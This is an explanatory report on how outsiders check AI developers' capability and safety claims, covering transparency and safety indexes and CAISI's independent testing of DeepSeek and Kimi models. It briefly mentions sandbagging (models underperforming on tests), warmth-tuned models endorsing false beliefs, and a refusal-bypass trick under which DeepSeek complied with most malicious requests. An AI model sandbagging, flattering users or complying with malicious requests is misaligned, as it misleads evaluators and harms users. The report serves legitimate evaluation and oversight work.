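# How outsiders check the performance and safety claims of open-weight and closed AI developers

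## What do AI developers publish, and what does it take to check a claim?

Companies that build large AI models may claim that a model solves a certain number of programming problems in a set, refuses to help with a cyberattack, or cost a certain amount to train. Customers, researchers and governments act on such claims, usually without having seen the evidence. How much of the evidence they could see depends on what the developer has made public. Some developers let anyone download the whole model but publish few safety results, while others keep the model on their own servers and publish long safety documents describing tests that outsiders mostly cannot rerun.

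### Models, documents and tests

Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a large language model such as GPT or Claude is essentially an enormous collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model can predict and generate text. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

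Kimi K3 is an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, is a closed model, which users can reach only through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests) that Anthropic or a partner runs. A fully open model comes with its training code and training data as well as its weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium in Switzerland released one, but such releases are rare. In August 2026, Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay calls the usual practice "open distribution", because people can run the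 model without knowing what data it was trained on.

Developers publish documents such as technical reports and system cards alongside their models. A technical report describes how a model works and how it scored on tests. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the architecture and training recipe of a family of open-weight models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. A system card describes a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The one attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and describes how outside experts tried to provoke harmful answers.

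Most of the scores in these documents come from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks such as MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects on which GPT-4 got 86.4% right. A score also depends on the harness, the software and settings around the model during the test. On one set of grade-school science questions, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 25 solved examples before each question. The same table lists a score for Google's PaLM, the best of the other language models tested with solved examples and no benchmark-specific training, but that score came from a run with eight examples. GPT-4 scored eleven points higher than PaLM, and a reader cannot tell how much of that lead came from the extra examples. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can also inflate a score. OpenAI found that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench were in GPT-4's training data,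 and left that benchmark out of its results.

### How practice split

OpenAI disclosed less about each new generation of GPT. It released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019. It withheld the weights of GPT-3, but the model's size, 175 billion parameters, was public. For GPT-4, in March 2023, it disclosed neither the weights nor the size. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) lists the sizes of the two older models but describes GPT-4 only in general terms, as a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data and then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share further details with other third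 parties.

Yet the same document was unusually open about risk, and readers learned more from it about what could go wrong with GPT-4 than about how OpenAI had built the model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits it with setting a precedent for the industry by presenting benchmark scores, safety disclosures and plain statements of the model's limitations together.

Meta, by contrast, let people download the weights of Llama in 2023, although under a restrictive licence and without the training code. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, reports that R1 performed as well as o1, a closed OpenAI model, on a number of benchmarks. Some developers of closed models have since released weights too. OpenAI released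 two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2, and Amazon released the weights of a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026.

Open-weight models now trail closed models in ability by a matter of months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and found when a publicly available closed model first reached each one. A closed model had reached the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days earlier and that of Amazon Ergo 177 days earlier. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer. Even so, buyers and regulators can no longer treat open-weight models as weaker products that need less evidence.

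### Two gaps, and why governments care

Arguments about openness often confuse two gaps. One is the gap between what a developer knows about its model and what everyone else knows. A developer knows what data it used for training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it keeps much of this private. Bengio and colleagues call this an information asymmetry. It applies to Moonshot, which releases model weights, as much as to Anthropic, which doesn't, because the weights don't include any of this information.

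The other gap is disclosure asymmetry: developers disclose different things, so outsiders can check a claim about one company's model but not the same claim about another's. Transparency scores, which rate developers on how much they disclose, measure part of this gap. Disclosure can also differ within a single company. Google publishes the weights and recipe of Gemma but, as Scientific American notes, reserves its most capable systems for services it controls.

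Unequal disclosure and the difficulty of checking claims need different remedies. A law requiring every developer to publish the same safety document would reduce the differences in what developers disclose, but outsiders might be no better able to tell whether the documents were true. If every developer released its weights, outsiders could test every model but would still have to guess about the training data.

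Governments deciding when to regulate AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": rules made on thin evidence may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to the risk. Companies prolong the wait when they keep evidence to themselves. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their intellectual property and the security of their models, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. Some of what they withhold bears directly on safety. For example, researchers have shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats, so it would help regulators to know what a developer filtered. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall the weights, so a test that uncovers a danger a week later comes too late to withdraw the model.

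Even when developers accurately report the results of tests before release, a model may behave differently in real use. Bengio and colleagues call this difference an "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so checking those scores would not have revealed the problem.

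### Five kinds of claim

What outsiders might want to check falls into five kinds:

1. what a model can do;
2. how it behaves, and how well its safeguards hold;
3. how the developer trained it, and at what cost;
4. how the company uses it internally;
5. how the company manages risk.

The most familiar claims are about what a model can do. Scientific American reported that, in Moonshot's own benchmark results, Kimi K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and below Claude Fable 5.

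Claims about safeguards also come as percentages, but they are harder to interpret. The French company Mistral states that its open-weight model Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of harmful requests, averaged over three public tests, according to the Russian-language news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral also warns that the protections on its own API are not included with the weights. Anyone who hosts the model therefore needs to know whether the 96.6% was measured on the model alone or with those protections.

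Developers make claims about training, such as DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI stated that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next word, from much smaller models. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computing power spent on training and a, b and c are constants, to runs that used up to 10,000 times less computing power than GPT-4. The published chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers don't know the absolute value of C for any run. They can see that the curve passes close to GPT-4's final loss, but they can't repeat the prediction without the smaller models.

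Internal use matters because a company's public product may not be its strongest model. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Testing a public product provides no evidence about which models staff use, for what work, or under what restrictions. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Outsiders can easily confirm that such a document exists, but it is harder to confirm that the company did what it promised, such as holding back a release until the required tests were complete.

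### Three strengths of checking

The simplest check is to rerun the developer's own test. This requires the tasks and their answers, the harness with all its settings, the same version of the model, and money for computing. If the benchmark is public, the model is open-weight and the developer has described its settings, a well-equipped laboratory can do this without asking anyone. Outsiders may not be able to test the same version of a closed model, because companies often update their systems. The model behind the API in June may not be the one that produced the score in March. If the developer wrote the test and keeps it private, only evaluators it invites can repeat it.

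If outsiders rerun a test and get the same score, that is evidence that the developer reported its result accurately, but not that the test was any good. A model that saw the test questions during training will score just as well the second time. OpenAI checked GPT-4 for this kind of contamination by searching the training data for test questions, and nobody without that data can repeat the search.

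Running a new test gets around this, at least if the tasks are fresh and private. It requires experts to write and grade the tasks, and access to the model. How much access is a point of contention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer. The paper proposes four levels of audit. Even the lowest requires several saved versions of the model, the text of its intermediate reasoning, and the option of switching off the filters that block certain requests and answers. An audit at this level takes from a few weeks to a few months and, by the paper's very rough estimate, costs $300,000 to $600,000.

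New tests are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. An evaluator who gets a model to write a working attack on a computer system has shown that the model can do it. But if three weeks of trying produce nothing, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found how to elicit it. Models can also do worse on tests than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues note that this has happened in experiments.

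The strongest check is to inspect internal evidence, such as training and testing logs, records of computing power, minutes of the decision to release, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of auditing. At the second, auditors would spend months on such material, at a cost of perhaps $1 million or more, and rerun a sample of the company's private tests. They could then detect that a company had published only its flattering results or had skipped its own release rules. They would still be assuming that the company was not actively deceiving them, and they would probably miss a training run it had concealed. The two highest levels aim to catch deliberate concealment, but Brundage and colleagues did not consider either feasible when they wrote.

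Outside tests can do much to check claims about ability and behaviour, but checking claims about training, internal use and risk management mostly requires internal evidence. Fully open models are a partial exception, because an outsider could in principle repeat their training with the published code and data, though developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues wrote their scheme for closed models and say that only part of it applies to open-weight ones. A researcher who downloads Kimi K3 can test it for as long as she can pay for the hardware, but she has no record of how Moonshot decided to release it.

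## Who publishes what, and do the differences follow national lines?

Moonshot, a Chinese company, releases its model weights, while Anthropic, an American company, keeps its weights private. Two indexes can help test whether this difference follows national lines. One measures how much developers disclose, and the other grades their safety practices.

### What the transparency index counts

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators. It is the third edition of a yearly exercise that began in 2023. "Foundation model" is a common academic term for a large model that other products build on. Each indicator is a question about the company's flagship model, and a sufficient public answer earns one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour, computing power, energy and money.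 Thirty concern the model itself, including its architecture, its test results and how the company released it. The other 36 concern what happens after release: who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules, and whether it reports incidents.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report answering every indicator. The researchers wrote the reports for six others themselves, using company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. One researcher who reads Chinese read the material that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published in English. An AI agent built on Claude also searched the same kinds of sources. It found extra information on about thirteen indicators per company and missed information that people had found on about eight. People had to check its results because it also returned irrelevant material.

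Two team members then independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores or add disclosures, which raised the average by almost ten points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained nineteen. A score therefore depends partly on how much work a company put into the exercise. It also shows only that the company disclosed something, since the method doesn't include auditing whether the disclosure was true.

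| Company | Country | Model scored | Weights | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | US | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 4 | Closed | Index authors | 46 |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | US | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
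| OpenAI | US | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index authors | 32 |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3 | Open | Index authors | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index authors | 18 |
| Midjourney | US | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index authors | 14 |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 | Closed | Index authors | 14 |

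Companies disclosed least about training data. They averaged 15% on the five indicators that cover properties of that data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight companies scored zero. They averaged 26% on computing power, and only IBM and Writer stated how much they had used in the final training run. Companies did much better on the documents that customers and lawyers expect to see, averaging 69% on acceptable-use policies and 69% on release practices, which include terms of use and change logs.

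Disclosure of test results fell in between. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how far its model's training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not judge contamination. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI also published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but none released enough for anyone to rerun those tests.

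### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. However, the two editions used mostly different indicators. In 2025, 55 were new, nine stayed the same, and the remaining 36 came from rewriting, splitting or merging old ones.

Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could get a point for loosely describing several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in the later stages of training. It also had to release code and prompts to get credit for a repeatable test. A few changes made points easier to earn. Companies were asked only about their five largest data sources of each kind, and a company that lacked some piece of information got a point if it named the supplier that held it.

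The companies in the index also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were included for the first time and scored an average of 21.5. All fourteen companies in the 2024 edition had written their own reports, and many disclosed new information in them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

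Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions avoids distortion from changes in which companies were included. Seven of the nine scored lower in the later edition, including Mistral (down 37 points), Meta (down 29) and OpenAI (down 14), while IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The average fall across the nine was about six points, roughly a third of the headline figure. That average still reflects changes in the questions as well as changes in disclosure.

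Some companies became more secretive. In the 2024 edition, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Neither made the equivalent disclosure a year later. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

### Open weights with little else

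The five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, against 35 for the eight with closed ones. Most of that gap comes from IBM; the other four open developers averaged 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are far more widely known than IBM's or AI21's, averaged 30, below the closed group. Writer, which kept its weights private, had the second-highest score.

Developers that release weights do tend to disclose basic information about the model. People who download a model need to know its architecture to run it, so a developer that wants them to use the weights has little reason to hide the design. All five open developers earned at least three of the four points for basic model information, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. But open developers often left out information that users don't need to run the model, such as its training data,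 the risks the developer had tested for and the number of people using it. IBM was the only one of the five to release its training code.

DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 are a reasonable pair for comparing a Chinese open-weight release with an American closed one, because both came out in the first half of 2025 and their reports were prepared the same way. The index team wrote both reports from public documents, and both companies then commented on their scores. The table adds the flagship models of Alibaba, OpenAI and Google, and converts Wan and colleagues' percentages for each subject into points.

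| Subject (points available) | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 3 | Claude 4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data came from (12) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Properties of the data (5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power (9) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Basic information about the model (4) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capabilities (4) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards trained into the model (5) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
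| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Usage data (5) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All 100 indicators | 32 | 26 | 46 | 35 | 41 |

DeepSeek published more about how it built R1 than Anthropic did about Claude, but less about how it tests and polices its model. DeepSeek disclosed how long the final training run took, what chips it used, who supplied the computing power and how it divided that power among its teams. Anthropic earned no points on any of these. For risks and safeguards, Anthropic earned seven of the ten points and DeepSeek earned two.

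DeepSeek also scored zero for both monitoring and usage data. It could have reported on its own app and API, although it can't see what people do with copies of its open-weight models on their own machines.

Neither index rates Moonshot. Z.ai, which the transparency index lists under its older name, Zhipu AI, did not reply to the invitation to take part.

### Testing the national explanation

American companies averaged 43 and the others 35.5, while DeepSeek and Alibaba together averaged 29. These averages are weak evidence that the differences follow national lines, because IBM alone raises the American average from 36.5 to 43. Three of the four lowest scores in the table belong to Western companies.

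The method of gathering information also put the Chinese companies at a disadvantage. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others 25, partly because a company can disclose things in its report that no outsider could have found. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the six companies that did not write their own reports, and came second and third in that group, behind Anthropic and ahead of Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. Wan and colleagues add that they work in the United States and may have defined some indicators around American practice, for example by overlooking how Chinese companies deal with their government.

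Companies' scores differ more by type of customer than by country. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Writing their own reports helped all four business suppliers, but Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and averaged only 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business suppliers score higher because a firm building a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks, and so asks about its data and testing before buying. Thirteen companies are too few to prove this, but the gap between customer types is about five times the size of the one between American and other companies.

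Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. This is weak evidence of a shared Chinese approach to disclosure, since two companies that disclose little will match on most indicators because both score zero on them. Midjourney and xAI also matched on 88, and Alibaba matched xAI on 84. Alibaba and IBM, which both release weights, matched on only 31.

Both Chinese flagships in the index had open weights, but so did two American ones and an Israeli one. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have all released open-weight models alongside closed products. The 2024 edition of the index scored Mistral on an open-weight model and the 2025 edition scored it on a closed one, and in 2026 the company released the weights of Mistral Large 4. Mistral was French throughout, so its nationality can't explain the changes.

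### Grading safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes a second index, on how responsibly companies develop AI. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The institute gave them evidence on 37 indicators, which it had compiled from public sources and a questionnaire. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

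Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C. Meta received a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. The three that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

The differences follow national lines in one area, safety frameworks, which are the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. All five American companies had published one, while the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not, and neither had Mistral, the one European company. In the transparency index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral were similarly among the companies that had not disclosed what level of risk would lead them to hold back a model.

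The experts also gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, because they found little or nothing to assess. Z.ai, for instance, released GLM-5.2 without safety results. An F here means that evidence is missing, not that a company failed a test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that handles risk badly from one that discloses little.

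Grades were closer in the area the institute calls "current harms", which draws more on outside evidence. It includes scores on four safety benchmarks as well as reported incidents, privacy, watermarking and military use. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and DeepSeek (both D-) and xAI (F). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud therefore trailed the American leaders by much less on observed results than on documentation. That is a reason to be careful about inferring from thin documentation that a model is dangerous, but it is weak evidence that the models are equally safe, because the grade combines benchmark scores with other indicators.

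Public documents are good evidence of what a company has promised and when it changed those promises. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new versions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the finding as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

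Documents are much weaker evidence of what happens inside a company. The institute states that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It left out how well companies protect their weights from theft because companies rarely publish enough to judge. Relying on disclosure can also count against a candid company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside safety tests related to its own use of a model, and it reported that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The experts criticised this, but they could not have criticised the same practice at a company that did not disclose it.

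Some of the grade also reflects cooperation or opinion. The "information sharing" area includes whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It also includes whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement and still publish everything it knew about its models.

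### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Some companies gave reasons for withholding information from the transparency index. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive position and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful material in that data. It also argued that precise figures for computing power and model size, combined with a description of the architecture and data, could let competitors or criminals work out its methods.

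Wan and colleagues suggest further motives for withholding information. Developers face copyright lawsuits over training data, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, so a published list of sources could become evidence against the company. Companies also have more reason to publish capability results than risk results, because good capability scores help sell a model, while a published finding of risk could help someone who later sues over harm. This may partly explain why twelve companies published capability results at release and only four published risk results.

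Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy about training is largely a choice, because IBM earned all 34 points for the resources that went into its model. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose all of this and stay in business, but OpenAI or Google might lose more by doing so. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and competitors have less to gain from copying a small model than one of the strongest in the world. In general, the companies thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

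Security concerns also justify less secrecy than they might seem to. Eight companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they guard their weights in enough detail to earn the point, even though this sounds like the most sensitive disclosure. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security.

Companies that disclose a lot often have customers who want them to. IBM markets Granite to businesses as secure and well governed, and publishing the model's data sources supports that pitch. Alibaba can make money from giving away weights because it runs a cloud business and can charge people who rent its machines to run the models. DeepSeek's owner is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so DeepSeek may be under less pressure to make money from each model. Neither cloud revenue nor a hedge fund owner gives a company much reason to publish safety tests.

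Chinese developers may also have less reason to address the public about safety because they answer to regulators. The Future of Life Institute says that Chinese rules require companies to register their algorithms and complete security assessments before launching a service, and that this may partly explain why voluntary safety pledges are scarce. Some evidence that seems to be missing may therefore be in government files. But when the institute compiled its evidence, no binding Chinese regulation or national standard explicitly covered the severe risks that American safety frameworks address, so the files may not include tests for those risks.

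## What can outsiders check when a model's weights are public?

Testers who have a model's weights can rerun the developer's tests and add their own, and the developer can't see the new questions or stop the work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran both kinds of tests on DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026.

### Repeating DeepSeek's result

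DeepSeek had published its own scores in a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The main table compares V4 Pro's results on 22 measures with those of three closed American models and two other Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro trailed the best models on reasoning tasks by about three to six months. The scores suggested a smaller gap. CAISI (2026) points out that they put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

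CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers, so it didn't depend on DeepSeek's API. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommends, including the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer. It repeated one of the tests DeepSeek had run, GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts tend to get right and most other people get wrong. DeepSeek had reported 90.1%, and CAISI got 90%.

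The match supports DeepSeek's figure, but CAISI repeated the test mainly to check its own setup. A wrong setting can give a good model a low score. Once CAISI had reproduced a known score, such an error was a less likely explanation for any later low score.

GPQA-Diamond only requires a model to read a question and pick an answer, so the check wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only when a model uses software tools over hundreds of steps. The only other test that both DeepSeek and CAISI ran was SWE-Bench Verified, which requires a model to fix real faults in published software. V4 Pro scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's run and 74% in CAISI's.

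CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token budget. DeepSeek allowed the model up to 500 steps, while CAISI capped the total amount of text the model could read and write. However, Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's table, so CAISI's harness may have suited Opus better than it suited V4 Pro.

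Outsiders can't reproduce some of DeepSeek's results even with the weights. For example, DeepSeek had human judges compare V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, and V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the time. DeepSeek wrote the tasks and ran the comparison in its own harness, so an outsider would have to build a different test.

### Adding tests that DeepSeek had not reported

CAISI ran nine tests in all, seven of which do not appear in DeepSeek's table. The scores below are percentages.

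| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
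| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Contest mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro scored six points below GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, on GPQA-Diamond and 34 points below it on PortBench. Based on all its tests, CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

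DeepSeek's table could give readers too high an opinion of V4 Pro even if every score is accurate, because it includes no hacking test and no ARC-AGI-2. These omissions don't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results. CAISI keeps the tasks in its PortBench test private, so DeepSeek couldn't have reported a score on it. DeepSeek also didn't report results for FrontierScience or any of the three mathematics contests, and V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all of them. V4 Pro's weak results were in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles, so an overall judgment of the model depends on how much those skills count.

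Contamination could explain part of the pattern. PortBench and the set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, whose tasks aren't public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 and 17 points on these two, and did much better on most of the public tests. But it also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on public puzzles, so contamination probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. That result is slightly weaker evidence than the others, because CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of the puzzles and estimated its score on the full set.

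The comparison with GPT-5 depends on the same few skills. CAISI had published GPT-5's results on four of the nine tests in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot. V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all four, by 90% to 87% on GPQA-Diamond, 74% to 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 92% on SMT. If CAISI used comparable settings both times, V4 Pro must have done worse than GPT-5 on the other five tests to end up level with it overall. A company that wanted a model for mathematics would have little reason to consider V4 Pro eight months behind.

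The same problem arose in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3's scores on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or work with software tools, and that none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

Outsiders soon filled some of the gaps. Early results from the research group Epoch AI on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put K3 behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly tested K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the strongest closed models built attacks that let them run any code they liked on the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks,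 while K3 did so in none.

Z.ai claimed that its open-weight model GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored about 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

### Putting every model on one scale

CAISI uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, to turn the nine scores into a single figure for ability. If two students take different exams, their raw marks aren't comparable, because one exam may have been harder. The method uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

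In the version that CAISI uses, the probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Not every model needs a result on every benchmark.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales ability scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

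GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time.

The same lead produces different gaps in success rate depending on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 solves it about 99% of the time, a gap of about nine points. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, the formula implies about 61% for GPT-5.5, a gap of about 51 points. A test that is easy for both models will therefore produce similar scores even when one model is much more capable.

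CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds probably lies between about 11 and 18. That range accounts for imprecision in CAISI's measurements on the tests it chose, but not for how the result might change with other tests.

The choice of tests matters because the formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If that were strictly true, the model with the higher number should do better on every test. Opus 4.6 scored 999, about 200 points above V4 Pro, yet V4 Pro did better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. The overall score is an average of different strengths, and CAISI chose to weight hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, so it counts for more than any one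 of the mathematics contests.

### Should readers trust CAISI?

Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's held-out tests, which did the most to separate V4 Pro from the American models. Anyone can download V4 Pro and repeat the GPQA-Diamond result, but repeating the PortBench result requires tasks that CAISI hasn't published. CAISI said it would publish a full description of PortBench later, which would let readers judge the design but not confirm the scores. Publishing the tasks would let outsiders confirm the scores, but developers could then train their models on those tasks.

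CAISI also works for a government that sees China as a rival. It is part of the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common trick to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

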